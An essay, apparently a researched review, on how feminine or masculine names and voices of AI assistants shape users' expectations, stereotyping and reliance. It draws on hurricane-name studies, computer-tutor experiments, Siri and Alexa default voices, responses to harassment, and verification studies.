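| Black names, less benefit from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points | 79 of 90 | 13 of 90 | 16% |

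The effect on callbacks is robust, but its interaction with résumé quality in the same experiment is much less certain. Interactions are generally harder to establish than main effects, and the hurricane finding is an interaction estimated from 92 storms, a few of which accounted for a large share of the deaths.

The résumé experiment shows that a name alone can change important decisions people make in their ordinary jobs. It does not show that a feminine name on a machine would have the same effect, because employers took the names as evidence of a real person's race, while no one takes a storm's or an assistant's name as evidence that it is a woman.

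The death records are weak evidence that feminine hurricane names increase deaths. They don't rule out a small effect, which would be very hard to detect with so few storms. In comments reproduced on Andrew Gelman's blog, Freese complained that the university's press release had quoted a psychologist calling the study "proof positive", a description the re-analyses contradict.

None of these criticisms affects the six experiments, because they did not use the death records. The experiments still support the narrower claim that people who know little about an imaginary storm judge it milder when it has a woman's name. The theoretical ecology post urged readers to repeat the experiments, since they are easy to run.

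### Four predictions for AI assistants

If people respond to an assistant's name the way Jung and colleagues believe they respond to a storm's, four predictions follow. Each would need its own test, and the hurricane research supports some of them better than others.

A name should shift users' expectations when they know little else about an assistant. The students in the first hurricane experiment saw only names, much as someone opening an unfamiliar app may know only that its assistant is called Emma. Researchers could ask new users how capable they expect Emma or James to be before they use it, and ask again after a week. The difference in expectations between the two names should be largest before use.

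If the hurricane effect carries over to assistants, users would also take fewer precautions with a feminine-coded one. In the hurricane experiments, the precaution was leaving home. With an assistant, it might be checking an answer against another source or reading an email before the assistant sends it. To test this, researchers would have to record how often users take such precautions.

The third prediction, that the effect grows with the stakes, has the weakest support because it comes from the interaction between name and damage in the death records. Jung and colleagues argued that a missed precaution does more harm in a severe storm, not that people are more biased about severe storms. Suppose users check 50% of Emma's answers and 60% of James's, whether the question is about a soup recipe or a dose of medicine. The bias is the same in both cases, but an unchecked mistake about the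 dose could put someone in hospital. An experiment could therefore find the same gap in checking at low and high stakes and still be consistent with the theory.

Lastly, the effect should appear even in people who don't endorse the stereotype. Someone who sincerely says that Emma and James are equally reliable should still treat them differently. To test this, researchers would need to measure users' beliefs about women and men separately from the experiment, preferably well before or after it so that the questions don't reveal its purpose. They would then check whether those beliefs predict who treats the two assistants differently.

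### Where the comparison breaks down

A hurricane strikes once, but people may use an assistant several times a day and can learn how good it is. Suppose a new user expects Emma to be right 70% of the time and James 80%, and holds each expectation as firmly as if it came from ten answers. The user then sees 90 answers from each, 81 of them correct. Combining the old expectation with the new evidence gives (7 + 81)/100, or 88%, for Emma and (8 + 81)/100, or 89%, for James, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one. The gap shrinks this way only if users find out which answers were right. They soon learn whether driving directions were correct, but may never learn whether a summary of a long contract was, and the first impression could then last.

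Many assistants also have a voice. Users hear its pitch, accent and liveliness in every reply, while they may see the name once and forget it, so a voice might have a larger and more lasting effect. Voice studies also have more stimulus confounds, so researchers can't assume that a result about names applies to voices, or vice versa.

Hurricanes and assistants differ most on the second prediction. A hurricane is purely a threat, so if a feminine name makes it seem gentler, people see less reason to protect themselves. An assistant is mainly a source of help that sometimes goes wrong. Users may check Emma's answers less if the name makes the assistant seem warm and harmless, but more if it makes the assistant seem less competent. The stereotype of women as warmer but less competent could have both effects, and the hurricane study doesn't show which is stronger.

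The names are also chosen differently. Storms get theirs from fixed lists, under a procedure set up by an international committee of the World Meteorological Organization, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Naming History and Retired Names*. Companies choose an assistant's persona to suit the product and appeal to its likely customers. Comparing users of feminine-coded and masculine-coded assistants therefore mixes up the effect of the persona with the effects of the product and its customers, much as comparing storms across decades mixes up the effects of names and dates.

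Researchers who study assistants can avoid this problem by assigning the persona at random. They can also recruit thousands of people in a few weeks, while the hurricane data grew by only about three storms every two years.

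## Computer tutors and the match between voice and task

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) began this line of research with an experiment on only 40 participants. In *Are machines gender neutral?*, they removed every gender cue from a computer except its voice, and did not mislead anyone about where the voice came from. Participants still applied all three of the tested gender stereotypes to the machine.

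Clifford Nass and his Stanford colleague Byron Reeves ran dozens of experiments using the same method, which Griffin describes in *The Media Equation*. Each time, they took an established finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a machine, and ran the original experiment again.

### The talking tutors of 1997

In an experiment Nass describes in *Synthesize This*, a computer with a male or female human voice taught participants about love and relationships and about engineering. A second computer with a different voice, also male or female, then praised the first one's teaching. Participants rated the tutor on qualities such as competence and friendliness. The words were the same whichever voices people heard.

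Participants thought the female-voiced tutor was more informative than the male-voiced one about love and relationships, and less informative about engineering. According to Nass's later book, *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, men and women stereotyped the computers alike. When the second computer had a male voice, people rated the tutor as more competent and friendlier, whichever voice the tutor had. Nass attributes this to people taking praise from men more seriously.

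With only 40 participants, the experiment could detect only large effects. If half of them heard each tutor voice, the difference between the groups had to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, roughly twice the difference in how warm people judge women and men to be. The effects it found are probably overstated, as are those in the smaller hurricane experiments.

Human speakers also differ in accent and liveliness, which could explain part of the result. Nass's team later ran an experiment with a plainly synthetic voice, hoping it would remind people that gender makes no sense for a machine. The computer gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether someone should try to become a pianist or choose the safer path of medical school. The male voice still influenced people more than the female one. People also agreed more with the voice that matched their own gender.

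In a 1995 Stanford University News Service press release, *Social science research influences computer product design*, Nass argued from these experiments that women's dress and behavior cannot be to blame for stereotypes about them, because people stereotype a computer as a woman even though it does not dress or behave like one.

### Are people still polite to computers?

Reeves and Nass thought such reactions were automatic. They argued that for most of human evolution, anything that behaved socially was a living creature, usually a person, so the brain has no separate way of responding to machines that behave socially. If they were right, experience with computers should make no difference, and the early experiments should give the same results when repeated decades later.

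Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating a 1994 politeness experiment. The experiment relied on people's habit of judging someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking. A desktop computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, announced that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. The participant then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

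In the original experiment, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 when people gave their ratings on the same computer and 4.5 when they gave them on another one, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. Heyselaar tested 132 people in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. With that many people, the result rules out a politeness effect larger than about 0.4 standard deviations.

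Heyselaar argues that the effect depends on novelty. The original participants used computers for email and word processing, and a machine that taught and praised was new to them. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people today assume computers share data over the internet, and so might have been polite on both machines. The scores fit this second explanation, since both new averages are close to the original polite one. But this is weak support, because Dutch students in 2022 may give higher ratings than Stanford students did in the 1990s.

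Other replications don't settle whether novelty matters. Heyselaar notes that researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. It is hard to judge which of these machines were novel at the time without being influenced by the results. Schneider, in a dissertation on voice assistants, describes a 2004 study in which flattery from a computer worked on experienced users but had no effect on inexperienced ones. If novelty were responsible for the social responses, the inexperienced users should have reacted more.

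People can also respond socially to a computer without treating it exactly as they would a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) gave participants the same interview but told some that the interviewer was human and others that it was a computer. Those who believed the interviewer was human tried harder to engage or appease it.

Heyselaar's result is strong evidence against the claim that everyone automatically treats every computer socially, but it is weak evidence about voice assistants. The computer in that experiment had no voice, name or picture and never called itself "I", so users had almost no basis for gender stereotypes. Politeness and stereotyping are also different, so someone who would never be polite to a computer may still assume that one with a female voice knows less about engines.

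### The tutors again, with modern voices

In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou rebuilt the 1997 experiment as an app called TutorBot. The participants were 85 students at the University of California, Davis, 61 of them women. Each student heard ten facts about love and relationships and ten about computers and technology, one set in a female voice and the other in a male voice. The voices came from Amazon's text-to-speech service and had American accents for some students and Spanish accents for the rest. All the students rated each tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability from 0 to 100, and took a test of which facts they had heard.

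The voice's gender had no significant effect on any rating or on memory, either overall or in combination with the topic. Students did rate the American-accented tutors higher on competence, knowledge and helpfulness, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could detect a bias of that size.

Jones and Zellou's study was less able to detect a small effect of the match between voice and topic. Every student heard one voice on each topic, so the test compares two groups of students. One group heard voices that fitted the stereotype, a woman's on love and a man's on computers, and the other heard the reverse. The study's regression coefficients imply that the first group rated its tutors about 0.3 standard deviations higher on competence and on helpfulness, with a margin of error of about 0.35, which is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one. On knowledge, the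 rating closest to the one in the 1997 finding, the gap was only 0.03, which makes an effect as large as 0.64 very unlikely.

Jones and Zellou suggest that gender norms may have changed since the 1990s, but their design also differed from the original. The app displayed each fact as text as well as speaking it, which may have drawn attention away from the voice. There was no second computer to praise the tutor, so the study did not test the finding about male praise. Jones and Zellou also cite a 2020 experiment by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likable but less competent than a male-voiced one. Recent studies have therefore found some stereotyping of voices, but not consistently.

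### Role congruity

Role congruity is the idea that people judge others by how well they seem to fit a role. People expect certain qualities of a nurse or a mechanic, and also of women and men. A person whose gender seems to suit the job benefits from both expectations. When the expectations clash, people may doubt that the person can do the job or dislike them for doing it. Alice Eagly and Steven Karau developed the theory in 2002 to explain prejudice against women in leadership. *When Gender Meets Super Expertise* (2026), which draws on their work, notes that these expectations often favour men in technical fields such as engineering and computing.

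According to Nass, when BMW introduced a navigation system with a female voice in Germany, many drivers objected to taking directions from a "woman" and demanded a recall, and the company switched to a male voice. The story fits the theory, but it doesn't show how common the reaction was or whether drivers would have accepted the same voice reading the news.

Role congruity theory predicts that a feminine-coded assistant will seem less competent at masculine tasks and more competent at feminine ones, whereas the plain stereotype that women are warm and men are competent predicts that it will seem less competent at everything. The theory would explain why the Chinese mothers in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender and Self-Disclosure* judged a female voice more competent as well as warmer, since many people would expect a woman to know more about childbirth. That experiment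 had no masculine task for comparison, so it can't confirm the explanation.

Research on robots gives the theory some support. Grassini et al. (2026) summarise studies in which people rated robots more favourably when their apparent gender, conveyed by cues such as voice and name, fitted the stereotype of their job, for example in healthcare or security.

### Very feminine assistants gain and lose the most

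The most direct recent test with AI assistants is *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine...* (Videira and DeAndrea, August 2026). Participants evaluated assistants that appeared female or male and performed either a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. The study measured three parts of credibility: competence (whether the assistant seems to know what it is doing), trustworthiness (whether it seems honest), and goodwill (whether it seems to care about the user's interests).

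Participants showed no overall preference for female assistants. Assistants they perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility of all on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine tasks. The task made no difference to the credibility of assistants they perceived as masculine.

Suppose people rate assistants' credibility from 1 to 7, and the averages come out as follows. These numbers are invented.

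| How the assistant seems | Advice on soothing a baby | Advice on repairing a gearbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Slightly feminine | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Very feminine | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

As in the earlier example of Emma and James, the main effect is zero, but the interaction is 1.6 points between the masculine and the very feminine assistant. In an experiment that used only slightly feminine voices, the interaction would be just 0.6 points and might go undetected.

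The main effect is zero only because the table gives the two tasks equal weight. If four in five questions to a parenting app are about babies, the very feminine assistant will average 0.8 × 5.8 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 5.48, well ahead of the masculine one. At a car-parts shop where four in five questions are about gearboxes, the same assistant will average 4.52. The two companies could truthfully report opposite customer preferences. So when a company defends a female default voice by citing user preference, it matters which tasks the users had in mind.

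Videira and DeAndrea's main finding concerns how feminine an assistant seemed to participants, which researchers can't assign at random as they can a voice. This weakens the case that femininity caused the difference. People who perceive an assistant as very feminine may also hold firmer views about which tasks suit women, and those views could produce part of the pattern. An experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of several voices, chosen in advance to range from slightly to very feminine, would avoid this problem.

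The result for masculine assistants conflicts with the simplest form of role congruity theory, which predicts that they should lose credibility on feminine tasks. Perhaps they don't because people treat a masculine voice as the normal voice of an expert on any subject, and consider whether a voice suits the task only when it is feminine. *The sound of persuasion*, an experiment with AI callers arguing about politics, found a similar asymmetry, in which only female-coded voices were penalized for going against stereotypes. The 1997 experiment can't show whether the task affected ratings of the male tutor, because it compared female and male tutors within each topic. The female tutor could rate higher than the male tutor on love and lower on engineering even if his ratings were the same for both.

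### Results that go against the pattern

*Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?* tested an AI finance coach, and both men and women rated it most favourably with a female voice. Role congruity suggests that a masculine voice should do better at giving financial advice, because many people associate money with men. Men preferred the female-voiced coach when it was unassertive, while women tended to prefer it when it was assertive.

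*Trust in gendered voice assistants* also found that listeners considered the female voice more competent and the male voice more secure, a pattern of trust that did not follow the usual stereotypes. The study suggests that voice assistants are acquiring a gender role separate from the roles people assign to women and men.

If so, role congruity could still hold, with users matching the voice to the role of assistant rather than to the topic. Most people who have used a talking assistant have heard a female voice answer questions correctly on many subjects, so to them a female voice may fit that role even when the topic is masculine. A user who asks about gearboxes might judge the voice as an assistant's, which favours a female one, or as a mechanic's, which favours a male one. Researchers could test this by presenting the same female voice and advice to some people as "your assistant" and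 to others as "your car expert". If the explanation is right, the voice should lose credibility only in the second group.

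## Siri, Alexa and the female default voice

Siri, Cortana, Alexa and Google Assistant each launched with only a female voice, according to West, Kraut and Chew (2019). *I'd Blush If I Could*, their UNESCO publication, makes the best-known case against the practice. If people now expect an assistant to sound female, that is largely because of the choice these four companies made.

| Assistant | Release | Source of the name | Male voice added |
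|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri | October 2011 | a Scandinavian woman's name | June 2013 |
| Microsoft's Cortana | April 2014 | a female character in the video game *Halo* | none by April 2019 |
| Amazon's Alexa | November 2014 | the ancient library of Alexandria | none by April 2019 |
| Google Assistant | November 2016 | the company | October 2017 |

In 2019, Siri's default voice was female in 17 of its 21 languages, including American English, and male in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. iPhone owners had to go through three levels of menus to change it.

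The companies also wrote characters for the voices. A Google designer told *The Atlantic* that the team had imagined Google Assistant as a young woman from Colorado with a history degree from Northwestern University, who had won $100,000 on a children's quiz show and enjoyed kayaking. Microsoft's writers gave Cortana invented opinions, likes and hopes. West and colleagues found that company representatives most often described their assistants as "helpful" and "humble". Samsung first labelled the female voice of its assistant Bixby "chipper" and "cheerful" and the male one "assertive" and "confident", then removed the labels.

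Some companies chose the voice to suit the job. In a Google television advertisement from 2018 and 2019, a female voice takes the user's order, then a more natural male voice phones the restaurant to book. Brokerage call centres in Japan used automated female voices to read out share prices and a male voice to confirm the trade. These are selected examples, but they fit role congruity theory well. A broader count by the EQUALS Research Group, part of a partnership on gender equality in technology, found that more than two thirds of 70 voice assistants had only female voices. The count gave little-used assistants the same weight as Siri.

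### Do users prefer female voices?

The companies mainly said that customers prefer female voices. Amazon and Apple cited academic research in support, and an Amazon representative told Business Insider in 2018 that its own research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant. Apple did not explain its choice for Siri in detail.

The best-known academic statement comes from Clifford Nass, who told CNN, as Quartz reports, that it is much easier to find a female voice that everyone likes than a male one. His claim is about how few people dislike a voice, not how many prefer it. Suppose 95 out of 100 customers would accept a certain female voice and 80 a certain male one, but 60 like the male voice best. A company offering only one voice should choose the female one, since it puts off 5 customers instead of 20. If it later offers both, most customers will pick the male voice. Nass's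 point could therefore justify the single female voices of the early years, but it doesn't show that most users wanted them.

West and colleagues reply that other research contradicts a general preference for female voices. They cite findings that most people prefer low-pitched masculine speech, that people like a male voice for authoritative statements and a female one for help, and that people generally prefer the voice of the opposite sex. Some of this evidence is no better suited to the question than the companies' evidence, because it isn't about voice assistants. The first finding comes from a study of which voices people prefer in leaders, and the last from a magazine article on why women like deep voices and men like higher ones.

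Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2020 survey about AI assistants in which most participants said they would prefer a voice that was not recognisably male or female. But the voice was hypothetical, and people may not know how they would feel about hearing it every day.

Apple gave Siri a female voice by default in the United States and a male one in Britain, which fits poorly with the idea that users everywhere prefer female voices. Commentators guessed that users in the countries with male defaults wanted a more authoritative voice. West and colleagues add that some of those countries have a history of employing men as domestic servants. Apple confirmed neither explanation.

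Usage counts don't show which voice people prefer, because many users never change the default. Leah Fessler, who wrote the Quartz article, kept Siri's British female voice partly out of laziness. A company can avoid this problem by assigning the first voice at random, as Google began doing in September 2019. *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries* (Ward, 2019) announced a second voice for German, French, Japanese, British English and five other languages or varieties. New users had a 50% chance of starting with either voice, and Google labelled the voices by colour instead of gender in the settings menu.

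If one voice in such a pair is female and the other male, the number of people who switch from each shows which they prefer. Suppose 500 people start with each voice, and 20 leave the female voice while 50 leave the male one. The female voice ends up with 530 users and the male voice with 470, which shows a slight preference for the female voice. If all 1,000 had started with the female voice and the same 4% had left it, 960 would still be using it, and the company might conclude that nearly everyone preferred it. Ward wrote that people don't always stick with the voice they have been using, but gave no figures.

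### How the assistants answered sexual insults

In February 2017 Fessler tested how Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home (a speaker that runs Google Assistant) responded to sexual harassment. Fessler used insults, sexual comments and demands for sex, and repeated them several times to see whether the answers became firmer.

The assistants mostly evaded the remarks, sometimes answered with thanks or flirtation, and rarely objected. Siri's first answer to "You're a bitch" was "I'd blush if I could", while Alexa thanked the user for the feedback. Google Home mostly apologised for not understanding. Cortana often ran a web search, which sometimes led to pornography. But it answered a request for sex with "Nope", and Fessler judged it the most resistant of the four.

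Siri told Fessler to stop only after she said "You're hot" or something similar eight times in a row. She then repeated harmless sentences such as "You are a giraffe", which served as a control, and Siri did not tell her to stop. Apple's writers had evidently prepared an answer specifically for repeated sexual remarks, and had set a high threshold for using it.

Such remarks were common enough for companies to plan for them. Robin Labs, which made an assistant for drivers, told Quartz that 5% of the interactions in its database were sexually explicit and that the true share was probably higher. A writer for Cortana said that many early users had asked about its sex life.

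Fessler argued that the answers reinforced a stereotype of women in service jobs as unassertive. But the test did not include a male voice for comparison. Siri already offered one, and repeating the same insults to it would have shown whether Apple wrote meeker answers for the female version. Companies also have a reason to write mild answers for any persona, because they don't want to offend customers. Amazon told Quartz that Alexa was supposed to discourage insults without "a snarky tone". A year later, the head of its Alexa engagement team said one guiding principle was that Alexa should not upset customers, according to Quartz's *Amazon's Alexa is now a feminist*.

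By then Amazon had changed some of Alexa's answers. In spring 2017 it added a "disengage mode", without announcing it, and Alexa began responding to sexually explicit questions by declining to answer or asking what the user had hoped to achieve. Apple took longer to change Siri's answers. MacDailyNews' *Apple under fire for Siri's responses to sexual harassment* (2017) quotes Fessler's December report that Siri still answered "I'd blush if I could" when a user called it a slut. By April 2019, when West and colleagues tested it with "You're a bitch", Siri answered that it didn't know how to respond.

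West and colleagues report that people credit Fessler's article and a petition with about 17,000 signatures with pushing Apple and Amazon to act. The petition dates from late 2017, after the #MeToo movement had drawn attention to sexual harassment, so it cannot explain Alexa's disengage mode, which Amazon had added that spring. Fessler's article appeared early enough to have influenced Amazon, but the company attributed the change to "customer and engagement feedback".

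With the new answers, the assistants stopped flirting but did not tell users that they had said anything wrong. Fessler wanted assistants to call a remark sexual harassment and explain why it was unacceptable. West and colleagues asked only for a flat "no" or "that is not appropriate".

### UNESCO's case against female defaults

West and colleagues took their title from Siri's answer. Most of the 2019 publication is about why women and girls have fewer digital skills than men and boys, and the last part connects that gap to assistants. The technical staff who build assistants are mostly men. In 2017 women held 23% of technical jobs at Apple, 20% at Google and 17.5% at Microsoft. West and colleagues think teams with more women would probably not have made most assistants female by default or had them answer harassment playfully, though they concede that the link between a company's staff and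 its products is "far from straight".

West and colleagues then describe several ways the assistants could harm women. Users give an assistant blunt orders and it follows them whatever the tone, which may teach users to associate a woman's voice with serving others. When it doesn't object to abuse, it may make abuse seem normal. Users may also hear its mistakes as a woman's, because it speaks in a woman's voice. They expected these risks to grow as the voices became more emotional and harder to tell from human ones.

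The evidence for these effects is mostly expert opinion. Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias, argued that people's associations depend on how often they encounter them, so more female assistants would strengthen the link between "woman" and "assistant". This is a reasonable prediction from research on bias, but it is not a measurement of how assistants affect users.

In a 2018 survey by the software company LivePerson, about 1% of respondents named Siri or Alexa when asked for a female leader in technology. That is weak evidence that people confuse assistants with women, especially as some respondents may have been joking. Only 8.3% had said they could name a leader, half of those gave a name, and a quarter of the people who gave one said Siri or Alexa. The survey is more informative about default voices. About 85% of respondents knew that assistants usually have female voices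 by default, and 53% had never thought about why.

West and colleagues made 18 recommendations. They asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to have users choose a voice during set-up, without descriptions such as "cheerful" or "assertive". They also wanted companies to explore a machine voice that is neither male nor female and to have assistants identify themselves as nonhuman at the start of a conversation. They suggested that governments require several gender options in the assistants they buy. Finally, they recommended studying whether an assistant's gender influences how men and women behave, which implies that the main claim about harm still needed testing in 2019.

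They also note that scripts for male voices tend to use exact numbers, while scripts for female voices use vaguer words such as "a few" and more personal pronouns. Focus groups found it unsettling to hear a male voice read a script written for a female one. If the male and female versions of a commercial assistant use different scripts, a difference in how users treat them could come from the words rather than the voice.

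### Assistants that claim to have no gender

Companies have answered critics by denying that their assistants have a gender. Siri compared itself to cacti and certain species of fish. In 2017 Alexa described itself as "female in character", but by April 2021 it said that, as an AI, it didn't have a gender. Apple told outside developers not to call Siri "he" or "she", and Google advised developers not to give a gender to the services they built for its assistant.

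Abercrombie and colleagues compared these claims with the pronouns in 39,123 reviews and forum posts, of which 22,559 were about Alexa, 15,208 about Google Assistant and 1,356 about Siri. Most pronouns for Alexa and Siri were feminine, while "it" was the most common for Google Assistant. Masculine pronouns made up about 6% of those used for Siri, which offered male voices, and less than 0.5% of those used for Alexa, which had none.

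These are percentages of pronouns, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of users. A reviewer who writes "she" ten times counts ten times as much as one who writes "it" once, so a few customers who write "she" often could raise Alexa's figure. The posts about Siri are also few, and all come from one Reddit forum. Even so, the feminine majorities for Alexa and Siri are so large that the companies' denials plainly had little effect on how people wrote about the two assistants.

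The team also tested whether the assistants' replies encouraged this. They asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?", and two researchers judged whether each reply expressed feelings or claimed to do things only people do. Google Assistant sounded human in 47% of its replies, Alexa in 22% and Siri in 12%. Yet Google Assistant was the one people most often called "it".

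The replies weren't especially feminine in style either. The team compared the assistants' word use with that of female and male film characters. On a measure where 1 means an identical pattern, Siri scored 0.80 for similarity to the female characters and 0.77 for similarity to the male characters, and the gaps for the other two assistants were smaller. The name and the voice are therefore the likelier reasons why people wrote "she", though the three products differ in other ways too.

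### Apple drops the default

On 26 April 2021 Apple released iOS 14.5, an iPhone update in which Siri "no longer has a default voice" (Apple, 2021). Users now chose a voice when they first set up a device. American English had two male and two female voices, according to The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default*. The change matched what West and colleagues had recommended two years earlier, but Apple did not mention them in its announcement and presented the change as part of its commitment to diversity and inclusion.

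The Independent's *Apple stop using 'female' or 'male' voice by default* reported that Siri seemed to be the first assistant to make this change, and that Google Assistant still started users with a female voice. The article overlooked that Google had been assigning voices at random in some languages since 2019. Alexa had only a female voice until July 2021, when Amazon added a male one and "Ziggy" as another name the assistant would respond to.

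Asking users to choose a voice removes the advantage of being the default, but users still have habits formed over ten years. Someone who has always heard Siri speak in a female voice may pick one because it sounds like Siri. Abercrombie and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021, and found no figures on how many people had chosen male voices when these were available but not the default.

### The dispute over "Sky"

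In September 2023, OpenAI gave users of its chatbot ChatGPT a choice of five voices, including a female voice called Sky. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a new version that used Sky for fast, expressive and sometimes flirtatious conversation. Many listeners thought it sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced a compassionate and obliging operating system in the 2013 film *Her*. On the day of the demonstration, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her".

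OpenAI withdrew Sky within a week. Johansson then said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI replied that Sky was another actress's natural voice, that it had cast her before approaching Johansson, and that it had never intended to imitate Johansson.

The dispute was about whether a company may use a voice that resembles a famous person's without their consent, which is a separate issue from female defaults. Sky was one of five voice options. But the reaction shows how much a voice can add to a persona. Listeners connected ChatGPT, a product with an impersonal name, to a particular fictional woman, and Altman's post encouraged this.

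### Names and voices in 2026

In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of the assistant that lets users adjust how fast and how expressively it speaks. The announcement did not mention a return to a default voice. MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) reported that a test version in August offered seven American and four British voices. Users chose an accent and then a type of voice in that version's settings, according to BGR's *How To Change Apple Maps' Voice*. The accents included Indian, Irish and South African English.

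Siri's expressiveness setting may also affect how feminine it sounds, because it changes the emphasis in Siri's speech and livelier speech tends to sound more feminine. Two people who picked the same voice could therefore hear different gender cues, so a study of Siri's users would need to record their settings as well as their voice choice.

Newer assistants have mostly launched with several voices instead of one. Google offered ten when it launched spoken conversation with Gemini in August 2024. Anthropic offered five when it launched voice conversations with Claude in May 2025. It named the voices after qualities of sound, such as "Airy" and "Mellow", similar to Google's use of colours.

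Newer assistants also have less clearly feminine names than Siri and Alexa. ChatGPT and Gemini are not ordinary names for a person. Claude is usually a man's name in English, though French speakers give it to women as well. Meta's Muse shares its name with the Greek goddesses who inspired poets and musicians, which gives it a feminine association, but Muse is rarely a woman's name. If a human name was the main reason people called Alexa "she", they should mostly write "it" about ChatGPT and Gemini and use "he" more often for Claude. Repeating the 2021 pronoun count would test this, especially among people who use these assistants only by text.

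## Assistants that make mistakes: whether a feminine voice lowers people's guard

In the hurricane experiments, people were less willing to leave home when an imaginary storm had a woman's name. Users of an assistant protect themselves by catching its mistakes in time. If the second of the four predictions is right and people take fewer precautions with feminine-coded machines, a user who asks for flour should be more likely to let a feminine-voiced assistant order a flower by mistake.

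### A speaker that confuses flour and flower

In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) studied how people respond to a voice assistant that makes mistakes. In their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, 21 women and 19 men each ordered six shopping lists of five items through what they believed was a prototype smart speaker. An experimenter behind a partition controlled its replies. On each list, the speaker confused one item with another that sounds the same. When the participant objected, it found the right item on the second attempt, then either apologised and took the blame or offered a $10 credit.

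Each participant heard a feminine, a masculine and an ambiguous voice, once with each remedy. The assistants had names such as Galaxy and Mist, which suggest no gender. The researchers made the ambiguous voice by raising the pitch of the masculine one about 12%. Participants rated it 3.93 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), so it was closer to a second masculine voice than to a neutral one.

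Participants rated the feminine voice slightly more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83) and warmer than the ambiguous one (4.03 against 3.79). Mahmood and Huang had expected the masculine voice to seem more competent, and suggest that people may see help with shopping as a woman's job. They had also expected apologies to suit the feminine voice and compensation, in the form of a credit, to suit the masculine one, but the ratings showed no such interaction. Regardless of the voice, participants were more satisfied with the credit and found the apology warmer.

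Two coders then watched the videos. Men talked over the assistant during its error in 19.8% of tasks and women in 9.6%, but the voice made no significant difference (p = 0.435). Men made more silent reactions, such as smiling, nodding or frowning, with the feminine voice (1.08 per task) than with the masculine one (0.53). When the assistant apologised, the figures were 1.47 and 0.61.

Mahmood and Huang conclude that men prefer a feminine assistant that apologises. The evidence is thin, because they counted frowns together with smiles, and men's satisfaction ratings show no such preference. One participant laughed 13 times at the apologising assistants, so a few expressive people could account for much of the gap among 19 men. They also ran more than 60 significance tests, about three of which would be significant by chance even if nothing had any effect.

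Mahmood and Huang say little about their closest measure of precaution, which is how often participants failed to notice the error. This happened in nine tasks, eight of them done by men. They do not report which voices these participants heard, and they left the nine tasks out of their analysis of behavior. They also excluded two people who had missed the error on five lists out of six. These choices make sense in a study of how people react to errors they have noticed, but they removed the people whose guard was lowest. Nine tasks would be too few to compare three voices anyway.

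### Liking an assistant and relying on it

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, acting on that party's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If a feminine voice lowered people's guard, it would increase over-reliance. A questionnaire about how friendly the assistant seemed could not detect that increase, because it would measure liking, which is distinct from both trust and reliance.

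People can be persuaded by an assistant they consider unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and a helpful one 4.1. The unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 61% of the time in the last round, significantly more often than chance. The review *Beyond the Machine* cites research in which users forgave errors more readily from female virtual assistants than from male ones, but forgiveness is also a poor guide to how people treat later advice, since someone who forgives a wrong order may check the next one more closely.

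A feminine voice might lower people's guard by making the assistant seem warmer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether warmth affects how much people check a chatbot's answers, without using any gender cue. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw plain answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. A browser extension recorded which other sites participants opened, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports.

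The friendly version raised the average warmth rating from 4.78 to 5.66 but had no significant effect on whether people checked. The margin of error was wide enough that a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. Checking seemed to be mostly a personal habit, since 82 people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere. A warmth rating is therefore a poor measure of how careful people are, which also depends on their habits, how able they think the assistant is, how serious a mistake would be for them and how much effort checking takes.

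The friendly style did affect which answers people chose, roughly doubling the odds that a participant would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues stress this result, but the estimated increase was almost as large when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057), so friendliness may simply make people more inclined to agree. Participants also had little at stake, since a correct answer earned them only £0.10.

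A feminine voice probably adds much less warmth than a page of emojis. In the study of calls to Chinese mothers, *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender*, the female voice scored 5.78 for warmth and the male voice 5.49, a gap about a third as large as the one Yazan and colleagues created. Suppose half of all users accept a wrong answer from a neutral assistant. Doubling the odds would raise that to 67%, and a third of the effect would raise it to about 56%. This calculation is rough because a voice and an emoji may create different kinds of warmth. An effect of six percentage points would be easy to miss in an experiment with 200 people.

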